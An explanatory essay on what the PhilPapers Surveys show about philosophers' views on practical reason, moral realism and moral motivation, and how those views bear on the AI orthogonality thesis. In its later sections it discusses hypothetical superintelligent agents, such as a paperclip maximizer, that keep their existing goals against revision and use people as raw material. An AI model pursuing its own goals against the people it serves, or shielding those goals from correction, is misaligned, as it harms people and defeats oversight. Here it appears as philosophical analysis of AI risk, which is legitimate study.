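# What surveys of professional philosophers show about practical reason, moral realism and the orthogonality thesis

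## What did the surveys ask, and who answered?

The PhilPapers Surveys are two polls of professional philosophers run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who direct PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. The first ran in November 2009 and the second in October and November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers asked where philosophers stand on long-running disputes, such as whether there is a God and whether the mind is physical. Some writers on AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend) have since used the answers to estimate how many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis, which was not a question in either survey.

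The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a machine could plan better than any government even if its only final goal were to get more postage stamps.

Neither survey asked about this. Few people outside AI alignment know the term, as the LessWrong post *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* points out, so anyone who wants a number has to infer it from answers to other questions. Four of them matter here. Each consisted of a topic and two or three labels to choose from, as listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*:

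- Practical reason, where the labels were Aristotelian, Humean and Kantian
- Meta-ethics, where the choice was between moral realism and moral anti-realism
- Moral judgment, where it was between cognitivism and non-cognitivism
- Moral motivation, where it was between internalism and externalism

Respondents saw those labels and no definitions.

### What the labels mean

Imagine a woman who sincerely judges that she ought to give part of her salary to famine relief and can explain why. Yet she feels no motivation to give, not even a weak one outweighed by the need to pay rent.

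The moral motivation question is about whether such a person is possible. Motivational internalism is the view that whoever makes a moral judgment necessarily has at least some motivation to act on it. In its current forms this is a modest claim, since other desires can outweigh that motivation. Internalists still have to explain why the woman seems to make the judgment without being motivated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out their explanations. She may not really be making the judgment, and may be using "ought" the way a criminal hoping for a shorter sentence uses "wrong" when he describes his crime to the judge. Or depression or weakness of will may have blocked the motivation. Motivational externalism denies internalism and holds that a moral judgment motivates only together with some further desire. Externalists can therefore accept that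 the woman makes the judgment and lacks the desire.

Internalists point out that when people change their moral judgments, their motivation reliably changes too. If a friend persuades someone who protests outside an abortion clinic that abortion is permissible, the protester will probably stop going. Externalists reply that a standing desire to do the right thing would produce the same change, and that moral judgments clearly motivate some people much more than others. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, suspects that the debate assumes too much, because moral judgments may not all motivate people in the same way. Strictly speaking, that would make externalism true, since some judgments would come without motivation, but a philosopher who held this view might still have hesitated to choose "externalism" on the survey.

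The question on moral judgment is about what kind of mental state the woman is in. Cognitivists hold that moral judgments are beliefs, so "I ought to give" can be true or false, just as "the charity has an office in Geneva" can. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments express desires or similar attitudes. On their view, anyone who sincerely makes the judgment already has some motivation, so the woman is very odd.

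Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. If the woman ought to give, she ought to give even if she and all her neighbours believe otherwise. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Definitions vary, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rough definition on which moral judgments can be true or false and some are literally true, but it doesn't mention independence. A philosopher who thinks moral truths depend on a society's conventions could therefore count as a realist under that definition. Realism also goes further than cognitivism, so a philosopher can accept cognitivism and reject realism. J. L. Mackie is the best-known example. He thought that moral judgments are beliefs about objective values and that there are no such values, so moral talk is in error in much the way that talk about unicorns is.

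The last question, about practical reason, is the closest to the orthogonality thesis because it concerns what reason can require an agent to pursue. On the Humean view, what an agent has reason to do depends on its desires, and reason does not determine its final goals. If giving would serve nothing the woman wants, she has no reason to give, and keeping her money is not irrational. On the Kantian view, rational agency itself imposes requirements on any agent, whatever it desires. If helping the starving is one of them, she has a reason to give despite her indifference, and ignoring it is a failure of rationality. On the Aristotelian view, reasoning well about action includes grasping what is good, which Aristotelians usually understand in terms of the flourishing of a kind of being. If generosity is part of a good human life, the woman has failed to grasp something good, and her practical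 reasoning is at fault as well as her feelings.

"Humean" is the most ambiguous of these labels because Hume's name is attached to two theories. The Humean theory of reasons holds that desires explain what we have reason to do. The Humean theory of motivation holds that belief never moves anyone without a desire. Defenders of the theory of motivation often point out that when two people both believe famine relief is a duty, one may donate to Oxfam while the other feels no inclination to. A philosopher can accept this theory and reject the theory of reasons. The planning document *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020) lists a separate yes-or-no question on each theory among those considered and left out. For this report, either would have been more precise than the three-way question that the survey included.

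### Why there were no definitions

Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What do philosophers believe?*, give three reasons for not spelling out each view in the questions. Doing so would have required many more arbitrary choices, and longer descriptions would have introduced their own ambiguities. People were also going to report the results with short labels anyway, so using the same labels in the questions was less misleading. In its guidance for the 2009 survey, PhilPapers encouraged respondents to choose the most natural interpretation and allowed them to look things up. Bourget (2020), in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey is here*, announced that the second survey would follow the same model.

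This seems like a reasonable trade-off for a general portrait of the profession. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to draw out the implications of an answer, since those depend on which version of a view the respondent had in mind. The question on moral motivation offers some evidence that respondents read the terms differently. Internalism and externalism, on the definitions above, are a claim and its denial, yet 3.2% of those who answered in 2020 accepted a combination of views, and another 6.3% called the question too unclear to answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

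### The 2009 survey

The first survey had 30 questions, including three of the four above. The fourth, on practical reason, was not included, so there is no 2009 figure for it.

Bourget and Chalmers set out to survey the regular faculty of 99 departments, 62 of them in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. Eighty-nine were PhD-granting departments in English-speaking countries with a score of at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of graduate programmes. The other ten, seven of them in continental Europe, were departments that Bourget and Chalmers and the people they consulted judged comparably strong in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments. They invited 1,972 philosophers, and 931 (47.2%) completed the survey.

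The survey was also open to people outside the target group, and 2,295 of them took it. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers break them down into 872 other faculty members or holders of doctorates, 829 graduate students, 217 undergraduates and 377 people with no listed affiliation. They brought the total to 3,226 respondents, of whom fewer than three in ten belonged to the target group and about a third were students. Bourget and Chalmers concentrate on the 931 people in the target group because percentages of all respondents would not be percentages of professional philosophers.

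Within the target group, an estimated 48% of men and 37.7% of women responded, but correcting for gender and region changed no main answer by as much as one percentage point. Respondents' specializations matter more here. Each respondent could name up to six areas, and only 102 of the 931 named meta-ethics, while 43 named the philosophy of action, the field that studies reasons, intention and the will. Most of the answers about moral motivation are therefore informed opinions from philosophers who specialize in something else.

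Asking a few philosophers what their colleagues think is a poor substitute for a survey. Bourget and Chalmers ran a second poll alongside the first, in which 216 members of the target group guessed the results. Leaving aside "other" answers, their guesses were off by about 15 percentage points on average.

### The 2020 survey

The second survey kept the 30 original questions, added ten new ones for everybody, and added a pool of 60 more, many of them specialized, for a total of 100. The question about practical reason was in this pool.

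The population also grew. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, it included all regular faculty of philosophy departments that grant a bachelor's degree and have at least four members. Elsewhere, it included philosophers who publish in English and work in departments with at least four such philosophers. All 7,685 philosophers in the population received an invitation, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

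The response rate was half that of 2009, so the people who answered could differ more from those who did not. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among respondents as in the population, and women and historians of philosophy were under-represented. Relatively few results moved by more than three points when Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and specialization, but they could not correct for differences that nobody measured.

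Each respondent had to answer the 40 main questions and ten more that the software drew at random from the pool of 60. They could then answer the remaining 50. About half of them, 925, answered all 100.

The results for practical reason therefore combine two groups. About 300 people, a sixth of the respondents, were randomly assigned the question as one of their ten, and the rest chose to answer it after finishing those ten. A typical question in the pool had about 800 such volunteers, more than twice the number assigned to it. Respondents who answered more questions were somewhat more likely to be men and to identify with the analytic tradition, although the correlations are weak (0.12 to 0.13). It is therefore worth checking the full result for practical reason against the answers of the assigned group.

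The surveyed population changed between 2009 and 2020, so the headline figures for 2020 don't show how opinion has changed since 2009. To measure that change, Bourget and Chalmers used 100 comparable departments, chosen in much the same way as the original 99. Of the 2,407 philosophers in these departments, 648 (27%) completed the survey.

### How answers became percentages

For each question, respondents could "accept" a view or "lean toward" it, and the published totals combine the two. Any reported share of philosophers who are moral realists therefore includes those who only lean toward moral realism.

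In 2009, those who would do neither could accept both views, reject both, accept an intermediate view or another alternative, call the question unclear, say there was no fact of the matter, say they were undecided, or say they didn't know the issue well enough. They could also skip the question. In 2020, respondents could also judge each option separately, accepting one and leaning toward another.

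Because of this last change, the 2020 results come in two versions. Inclusive figures count everyone who endorses an answer, so a philosopher who accepts both the Kantian and the Aristotelian view of practical reason is counted under both, and the percentages can add up to more than 100. Exclusive figures count only those who endorse no other answer to that question. The two versions differ by about half a percentage point for moral realism and by more for practical reason, where the options are easier to combine.

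A bigger difference comes from leaving out people who skipped a question or said they weren't familiar enough with the issue, as the main results in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* do. In 2020, 586 of the 1,785 respondents endorsed internalism about moral motivation, and 356 were left out for one of these reasons. Internalism therefore gets 41.0% among the 1,429 philosophers who felt able to answer, but 32.8% among everyone who took the survey. The choice matters much less for moral realism, where only 66 people are left out, so it is risky to compare percentages across questions without checking how many people each is based on.

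Comparing across years is even riskier. The published 2009 figures include respondents who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with the issue, counting them under "other". On matching terms (comparable departments, exclusive answers, and unfamiliar respondents included), support for internalism fell from 34.9% in 2009 to 29.6% in 2020, though comparing the 2009 figure with the 41.0% for 2020 suggests that it rose.

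### Limits that Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge

Bourget and Chalmers describe the 2009 target group as strongly biased toward analytic and English-language philosophy, and call the results a much better guide to the beliefs of philosophers in that group than to anyone else's. The 2020 survey reached more countries, but philosophers outside English-speaking countries were eligible only if they published in English. Of its 1,785 respondents, 1,430 described themselves as analytic and 113 as continental, and 1,004 worked in the United States.

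Neither survey included questions from non-Western or non-analytic traditions, because it proved too hard to find ones that enough of the target group would know and that suited multiple choice. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers report that respondents from other traditions often felt alienated by the 2020 questions, and they accept the criticism as reasonable. They also concede that the options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and that not everyone noticed the buttons for combining answers or writing in a new one. Someone whose view of practical reason draws on both Kant and Aristotle may have picked whichever seemed closer.

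Finally, they do not claim that a view's popularity among philosophers is evidence of its truth. In science, agreement among experts often counts as strong evidence, but Bourget and Chalmers note that philosophers arguably converge less over time than scientists do.

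## How many philosophers hold each view?

Most philosophers who answered in 2020 were moral realists and cognitivists. They split almost evenly on moral motivation, and none of the three views of practical reason was held by a majority.

| Question | Number answering | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|---|
| Practical reason | 888 | Aristotelian 38.7%, Humean 30.6%, Kantian 18.9% |
| Meta-ethics | 1,719 | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% |
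| Moral judgment | 1,636 | Cognitivism 69.3%, non-cognitivism 20.7% |
| Moral motivation | 1,429 | Internalism 41.0%, externalism 39.3% |

These figures are inclusive, and the remaining respondents endorsed none of the listed views. Many of them were undecided. On moral motivation, 11.7% of those who answered the question were undecided, and the two sides differed by only 24 people.

### Do non-Humeans have a majority?

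Of the 888 people who answered, 305 endorsed only the Aristotelian view and 141 only the Kantian. Together they make 446, or 50.2%, two more than half. Without the restriction to a single view, the totals are 344 and 168, but adding these to get 512, or 57.7%, counts anyone who endorsed both views twice.

The exclusive count leaves out philosophers who endorsed both the Kantian and Aristotelian views, though they should count as non-Humeans. A better count adds the 141 who endorsed only the Kantian view to all 344 Aristotelians, for a total of 485 (54.6%). At most 21 of those also endorsed the Humean view, so a narrow majority of the philosophers who answered, at least 464 (52.3%), endorsed a non-Humean view and not the Humean one.

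But another 249 philosophers saw the question and either skipped it or said they weren't familiar enough with the issue. Including them brings the total to 1,137 and lowers the Aristotelian share to 30.3%, the Humean to 23.9% and the Kantian to 14.8%. The Aristotelian and Kantian shares then add up to only 45%, even when people who chose both are counted twice.

The right denominator depends on the claim. "Most philosophers reject the Humean view" is a claim about philosophers in general, so the denominator has to include people who have never thought about the matter, since they have not rejected anything. A measure of how informed opinion divides would leave them out. The ratio between the camps is the same either way. On the exclusive count, nearly two philosophers endorse only one of the rival views for every one who endorses only the Humean view.

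Most of these answers came from volunteers, who don't seem to have skewed the result. Among the roughly 300 respondents whom the software assigned the question at random, including those who skipped it or were unfamiliar with the issue, 32.9% endorsed the Aristotelian view, 25.3% the Humean and 15.8% the Kantian. All three shares are slightly higher than in the full group, and the balance between them is nearly the same. But with only 300 people, each of these figures could be off by about five points through chance alone.

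### Correcting for who responded

Bourget and Chalmers's correction for gender and specialization changes each of these figures by less than five points. For practical reason, they applied the correction to the randomly assigned group. The figures below are shares of everyone who saw the question, so they are lower than those in the first table.

| View | All respondents | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
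| Aristotelian | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Humean | 23.9% | 25.1% |
| Kantian | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Moral realism | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Cognitivism | 63.5% | 60.7% |
| Non-cognitivism | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Internalism | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| Externalism | 31.5% | 29.9% |

None of the corrections changes which view comes first. The correction for moral motivation widens internalism's lead from about one percentage point to four. The Aristotelian share goes up, probably because specialists in ancient and medieval philosophy tend to be Aristotelians, and historians of philosophy responded less often than their colleagues.

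The corrected Aristotelian and Kantian shares add up to 50.9% of everyone asked. Given the double counting and the small sample, that is too close to half to show whether the two groups together form a majority.

### What the 62% for moral realism includes

Realism has a clear majority on any denominator, but the label covers a lot. The 2020 survey also had a more detailed question, called "Morality", in the pool of additional questions. PhilPapers gives these inclusive results for the 1,024 people who answered it:

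- Naturalist realism, on which moral facts are natural facts of the kind that science could in principle study: 31.6%
- Non-naturalism, on which there are moral facts and they are not natural facts: 26.6%
- Constructivism, on which moral truths depend on the attitudes of agents or on a procedure, such as what reasonable people would agree to: 20.8%
- Expressivism, today's main form of non-cognitivism: 10.6%
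- Error theory, which is Mackie's view: 5.3%

Only the first two are clearly realist in the sense that moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks. On the exclusive count, 52.3% chose one or the other, compared with 61.5% who chose realism on the two-way question. Different people answered the two questions, which could account for some of the gap, but about six points remain after Bourget and Chalmers's corrections.

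The most likely explanation is that constructivists divided between the two answers, because they count as realists on a loose definition but not on a strict one. Expressivists and error theorists make up at most 15.9% of those who answered the detailed question, well short of the 26.1% who are anti-realists on the two-way question. Anyone whose argument requires moral truths to be independent of everyone's attitudes should therefore assume that closer to half of philosophers believe in such truths.

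Answers about moral judgment show a similar mismatch, with 20.7% endorsing non-cognitivism but only about half as many endorsing expressivism. Answers to the moral judgment question also varied with question order. Among respondents who took a side, 80% endorsed cognitivism when the question came before one about whether concepts are innate, and 61% did when it came after.

Nobody has a good explanation for this order effect. Bourget and Chalmers found it while checking 9,900 ordered pairs of questions. It remained significant after a correction for that many comparisons, but they had not predicted it and leave open whether it was a fluke. If the effect is real, a sizeable minority of philosophers don't have a settled view on cognitivism. Cognitivism has a majority in both groups, so the order of the questions affects only the size of its lead.

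### What changed between 2009 and 2020

On matching terms, the three questions that appeared in both surveys gave these results at comparable departments:

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Cognitivism | 65.7% | 63.4% |
| Non-cognitivism | 17.0% | 17.6% |
| Internalism | 34.9% | 29.6% |
| Externalism | 29.8% | 33.2% |

Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is moral motivation, where a five-point lead for internalism became a lead of three and a half points for externalism. Bourget and Chalmers measure such shifts by "swing", which on a two-option question is half the change in the gap between the options. The swing toward externalism was 4.4 points, among the largest for any question. The same reversal appears in PhilPapers' weighted scores, which count accepting a view more heavily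 than leaning toward it.

Externalism leads at the comparable departments and internalism leads in the full 2020 results because the two results describe different groups of philosophers. At the comparable departments, which are mostly highly ranked PhD programmes, 192 respondents endorsed only internalism and 215 only externalism. In the full population the numbers were 545 and 523, which leaves 353 internalists and 308 externalists at all the other departments. Leaving people out of the denominator can't explain the reversal, since it raises both shares in the same proportion. The comparable departments have a higher proportion of analytic philosophers and of philosophers based in the United Kingdom, which may partly explain why the groups differ, but the survey does not establish the cause.

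Philosophers who took both surveys showed no net shift toward externalism. Among them, internalism and externalism were tied at 34.7% each in 2009 and at 32.6% each in 2020. Some may have switched in each direction and cancelled out, but these results don't suggest that philosophers at these departments were persuaded of externalism during the 2010s.

Internalism and externalism were tied in 2009 among the philosophers who answered both surveys, but internalism led by five points among all 931 respondents that year, so those who did not come back in 2020 must have been more internalist than those who did. Some had presumably retired and others didn't reply. The change at the departments therefore seems to result from different people answering, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to new hiring and how much to a lower response rate. Across the survey as a whole, Bourget and Chalmers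 find that younger philosophers who had not taken part in 2009 account for much of the difference between how views changed in departments and how they changed in individuals.

Among the same individuals, support for moral realism rose slightly, from 54.9% to 56.4%, while support for cognitivism fell from 69.1% to 62.9%. This is odd, because realism requires cognitivism. Much of the lost support went to "other" answers and only about two points went to non-cognitivism, so the drop may reflect growing doubts about the question more than conversions to non-cognitivism.

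### Which views go together

Bourget and Chalmers scored each answer on a scale from rejecting a view to accepting it and calculated the correlations between answers, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. A correlation of 0.4 or more is strong by the standards of this survey, and only about two dozen pairs of answers reach 0.5.

Among 743 respondents, the Humean view of practical reason has a correlation of −0.40 with moral realism. Humeans are therefore more likely than other respondents to be moral anti-realists, but one answer accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the other, which leaves room for many exceptions. The Humean view also correlates positively with naturalism about philosophy (0.39), roughly the idea that philosophy should be continuous with science, and negatively with the view that life has an objective meaning (−0.47).

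Views on practical reason correlate most strongly with views on normative ethics, the question of what makes acts right or wrong. Aristotelians tend to favour virtue ethics (0.50), Kantians tend to favour deontology, the ethics of duties and rights (0.50), and Humeans tend to favour consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally (0.49). The first two pairings are unsurprising, since Aristotle and Kant are the central figures in those traditions. The third is less obvious, because whether reasons depend on desires is a separate question from whether only outcomes matter morally. Humeans about practical reason also tend to be Humeans about the laws of nature (0.37), who think laws are just patterns in what happens.

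These views may go together because they share a scepticism about anything that science can't find. Or some respondents who were unsure what "Humean" meant may have chosen the philosopher they liked best. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the more respondents chose that way, the worse the 30.6% figure is as a guide to what philosophers think about reasons and desires.

Answers about moral motivation are harder to predict from other answers. In 2020 the strongest correlation that PhilPapers found between internalism and an answer to another main question was only 0.22. The totals in the cross-tabulations suggest that internalism's correlation with moral realism was about −0.13, with roughly 65% of internalists and 72% of other respondents accepting realism. The 2009 figures show a link in the same direction. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists externalism's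 correlation with realism as 0.194 and with cognitivism as 0.174. There is a good philosophical reason to expect this link. If moral judgments are beliefs, and beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, then externalism follows. The link is weak, which suggests that many realists reject the second premise or have not thought about how their answers fit together.

By contrast, realism and cognitivism are strongly correlated (0.60 in 2020 and 0.562 in 2009), so the survey's results on them can't be combined as if the two were independent.

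### Do specialists think differently?

Philosophers' views on practical reason vary somewhat by field. Decision theorists lean Humean (0.21), which makes sense, because they usually take an agent's preferences as given and study how to satisfy them. Philosophers of cognitive science and of social science lean slightly Humean (0.14 each). Specialists in ancient philosophy (0.26) and in medieval and Renaissance philosophy (0.27) lean Aristotelian. So a reader who knows philosophy mainly through decision theory will probably overestimate how many philosophers are Humeans.

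It is harder to say which of these groups has more relevant expertise, because people choose their field partly based on views they already hold. For example, a scholar who has spent thirty years on Aristotle was probably sympathetic to him at the start.

Meta-ethicists have the best claim to expertise on the moral questions. Bourget and Chalmers compared them with other respondents, leaving out "other" answers, and listed the differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level:

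| View | Meta-ethicists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | 83.0% | 76.8% |
| Non-naturalism | 39.2% | 28.5% |
| Constructivism | 18.3% | 24.8% |
| Expressivism | 16.3% | 11.3% |

Meta-ethicists are more likely than other philosophers to accept non-naturalism, which is firmly realist, and expressivism, which is usually anti-realist. They are less likely to accept constructivism, which falls between realism and anti-realism. The smaller differences are less certain, because Bourget and Chalmers tested so many answers that a few would have passed the 5% significance threshold by chance.

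The list of specialist effects does not include moral realism, moral motivation or practical reason. Specialists may still differ from their colleagues on these questions, particularly on practical reason, where fewer people answered and a real difference would have been easier to miss. But there is no evidence here that the overall figures for realism or internalism would be very different among specialists alone.

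## Which of these views conflict with the orthogonality thesis?

Whether a Kantian or a moral realist has to reject the orthogonality thesis depends mostly on what "intelligence" means. If it means capability, the thesis is that a very capable agent can pursue almost any final goal. If it means rationality, the thesis is that a perfectly rational agent can do so. A philosopher can reject the claim about rationality and still accept the one about capability.

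Bostrom defends the capability reading in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the paper that gave the thesis its name. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He prefers the word to "rationality" because some philosophers use the latter to mean more than that. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a brilliant planner and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

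The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom doesn't say that all goals are equally likely, or equally easy to build into a machine, and he allows for a few exceptions, such as an agent that badly wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues, reasonably, that people who worry about AI sometimes treat what is possible as likely. Because the thesis makes only the weaker claim, a philosopher who finds an amoral superintelligence very improbable can still accept it.

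### The argument from morality

A common objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. *Against Coercion* (2026), for example, argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align itself with objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

Getting from moral realism to a well-behaved machine takes more than that. The full argument has four steps:

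1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe them.
3. Believing them motivates any possible agent.
4. That motivation outweighs the agent's other goals.

*Against Coercion* itself points out that people can break moral rules, unlike physical laws. If so, an AI might also know moral rules and break them.

The PhilPapers Surveys covered step 1 directly and step 3 loosely, through the question on internalism. They had no question on whether intelligence leads to moral knowledge (step 2) or whether moral motivation outweighs other motives (step 4). In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) sets out much the same argument, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts. He calls step 2 "moral cognitivism" and cites Bourget and Chalmers's paper on the 2009 survey to show that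 philosophers dispute it. But that survey's cognitivism question was about whether moral judgments are beliefs. Someone can think that they are and also think that nobody, however intelligent, can find out which ones are true.

### Would an intelligent agent learn what is right?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals and give them up, as a human who had grown up with the goal of counting grains of sand could. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is presumably one of them.

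Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that a machine could write superb ethics papers and have no interest in acting on them. This is a good reply, but Dung concedes that the machine would have moral knowledge and disputes only that this knowledge would motivate it. Bostrom goes further and suggests that an agent could be superb at means-ends reasoning and still lack a faculty it would need to fully understand moral facts.

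If moral facts are natural facts that science could study, a machine with superhuman scientific ability should be able to discover them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some virtue theorists, such as John McDowell and Margaret Little, think that the moral beliefs that reliably move people are part of a whole outlook on how to live. A machine without that outlook might never form those beliefs, however well it reasoned.

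This is a problem for the argument from morality. Moral knowledge looks easiest for a machine to acquire if naturalist moral realism is true, but several of the best-known naturalists (Peter Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink) are externalists, who deny that moral knowledge has to motivate anyone.

### Would believing it motivate any possible agent?

Step 3 requires a version of internalism that applies unconditionally to every agent. Many internalists defend a weaker version, largely because of the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgments but, like the woman in the famine relief example, isn't moved by them. Externalists argue that internalism must be false because such people are easy to imagine.

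The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases that are harder for internalists than most. In the first, a woman who has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor decides that she has done enough. She loses all motivation to continue but still judges that she ought to, and she is neither depressed nor insincere. The second case comes from Adina Roskies, who studied reports of real patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients reason normally about moral questions but often don't act on their answers. They also lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies takes as evidence that they have no motivation. Her critics reply that the patients may have lost their moral concepts, or may be motivated after all.

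Internalists have responded to such cases by adding conditions. Each condition makes internalism easier to defend and less useful against the orthogonality thesis:

- Michael Smith holds that moral judgments motivate people who are practically rational. A machine could be very capable without being rational in his sense.
- James Dreier holds that they motivate people who are psychologically normal. If that means normal for a human, nothing follows about machines.
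- "Deferred" internalists require only that some connected moral judgments come with motivation, such as the aid worker's own earlier ones. Jon Tresan considers a version in which it is enough that such beliefs motivate people in the believer's community. On that version, a machine that lived among humans could have moral beliefs and be indifferent to all of them.

Other internalists keep the claim unconditional and deny that the amoralist really makes moral judgments. Dung applies this reply to a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Unconditional internalism allows for this case and implies only that the machine was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting". The reply protects step 3 but weakens step 2, because if nothing counts as a moral belief unless it motivates, intelligence alone may not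 be enough to produce moral beliefs.

Dung's point works well against internalists who think a judgment counts as moral only if it motivates, but less well against philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy, who think moral beliefs can motivate people by themselves. If Dancy is right, and a clever enough machine would form the same beliefs by reasoning, the machine might acquire a motive that nobody gave it.

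Defenders of the thesis often answer that a machine would protect its existing goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result, so it normally keeps the goal it has. But Häggström admits that this argument is slightly circular. It assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable final goal of that kind, which anyone who accepts all four steps denies.

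### Would moral motivation win?

Almost no philosophers hold a view that supports step 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation is ordinarily overriding.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on the Humean theory of motivation, which says that beliefs never motivate without a desire. If that theory is true, it blocks step 3. He gives three reasons why the orthogonality thesis could hold even if the Humean theory is false. An agent could have a standing desire strong enough to overpower whatever its moral beliefs made it want. High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Or someone might build a powerful system so alien that it had nothing we would recognize as beliefs or desires.

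*the domain of orthogonality*, a post replying to Bostrom, argues that self-motivating moral truths would still rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. This argument has some merit, because if knowing the moral truth always creates some motivation, then an agent that knows it can't have paperclips as its only final goal. On a strict reading, the thesis would have to exclude that combination.

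It is less clear that the agent would behave any better. A weak moral motive might matter when acting on it meant giving up very few paperclips. For example, an agent with a whole galaxy of metal might spare one inhabited planet. If that planet were its only source of metal, the agent would act on its stronger desire for paperclips.

### Which realists and internalists can accept the thesis?

An anti-realist internalist can easily accept the orthogonality thesis. If moral judgments express desires and there are no moral truths, then a machine that wants only paperclips has no moral facts to discover. It also makes no sincere moral judgments, because it has none of the desires they express, so its goal stays the same even though internalism is true of it.

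A realist externalist can also accept the thesis. Brink thinks that the motivating force of moral judgments depends on people's attitudes and desires. These may be deeply rooted in human nature, as Hume thought sympathy was. But a machine might lack sympathy, so it could know every moral truth without being motivated by any of them.

A philosopher can be both a realist and an internalist without rejecting the capability reading. Smith, who is both, thinks that the right act is the one we would want ourselves to want if we were fully rational, and that believing an act is right moves us insofar as we are rational. So a perfectly rational agent would care about doing right, which conflicts with the rationality reading. But an agent that is capable without being fully rational might not care at all.

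### An agent that only wants paperclips

Views about practical reason bear most directly on the rationality reading. Is a machine irrational if its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and it would use people as raw material? If so, is it also impossible, or at least less capable?

On the Humean view, the goal itself isn't irrational. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume says a passion can be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he adds, the mistake is strictly in the judgment, not the passion. A Humean could criticize the machine for trying to make paperclips out of sand, but not for wanting them more than it wants humanity to survive. Hume said it wasn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of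 the world to a scratch on his finger. Humeans can therefore accept both readings of the thesis.

Kantians can criticize the goal. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) argues that the requirement to take the means to our ends holds only if there are also principles that direct us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, Humeans can't accept the first requirement while rejecting all such principles.

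Wallace (2001) explains how Korsgaard derives morality from this. On her account, anyone who chooses something accepts a principle about what gives them reason to act, and accepting such a principle commits them to the Kantian moral law. The machine is therefore committed to that law as soon as it chooses to buy wire, so it is irrational for it to treat people as a source of wire. Wallace calls this approach "extremely ambitious", and many philosophers would reject at least one of its steps.

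If the argument works, the machine violates a commitment, but that doesn't make the machine impossible, since people often violate theirs. A Kantian might say instead that a system which recognizes no such principles doesn't really choose anything, so it isn't an agent. A paperclip-making agent would then be impossible, but a paperclip-making process could still do everything the agent would have done. Bostrom anticipates this by allowing for an "optimization process" without beliefs or desires. Korsgaard's argument also doesn't show that the machine would make fewer paperclips. It is about why an agent ought to take the means to its ends, and a chess program takes the means to checkmate without accepting that it ought to.

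Aristotelians can criticize a human who lived for paperclips. According to *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009), Philippa Foot held that acting on moral reasons is part of practical rationality. She based this on how we evaluate living things. In a passage from *Natural Goodness* quoted by Levy (2009), Foot notes that we judge an owl's sight by what owls need, and human memory and concentration by the life of our species. She asks why we shouldn't judge the human will the same way.

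This standard is hard to extend to a machine. Foot applied natural goodness only to living things, so a machine may not have any. If a paperclip machine belongs to a kind with its own standard, it might meet that standard very well by covering the Earth in paperclips.

*Aristotelian Naturalism* (2018) points out that Foot bases the norms for humans on our distinctive capacity for reason, which a machine might share. But she was describing how members of our species should live. A machine could reason as well as we do without needing friends, food or a childhood, so it isn't obvious why her conclusions about us would apply to it.

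Other Aristotelians might say that any good reasoner, human or not, grasps what is good. They would have to reject the rationality reading, but someone who follows Foot closely could accept it for machines. The survey offered both groups the same label, so it can't show how many Aristotelians think their standard applies beyond humans.

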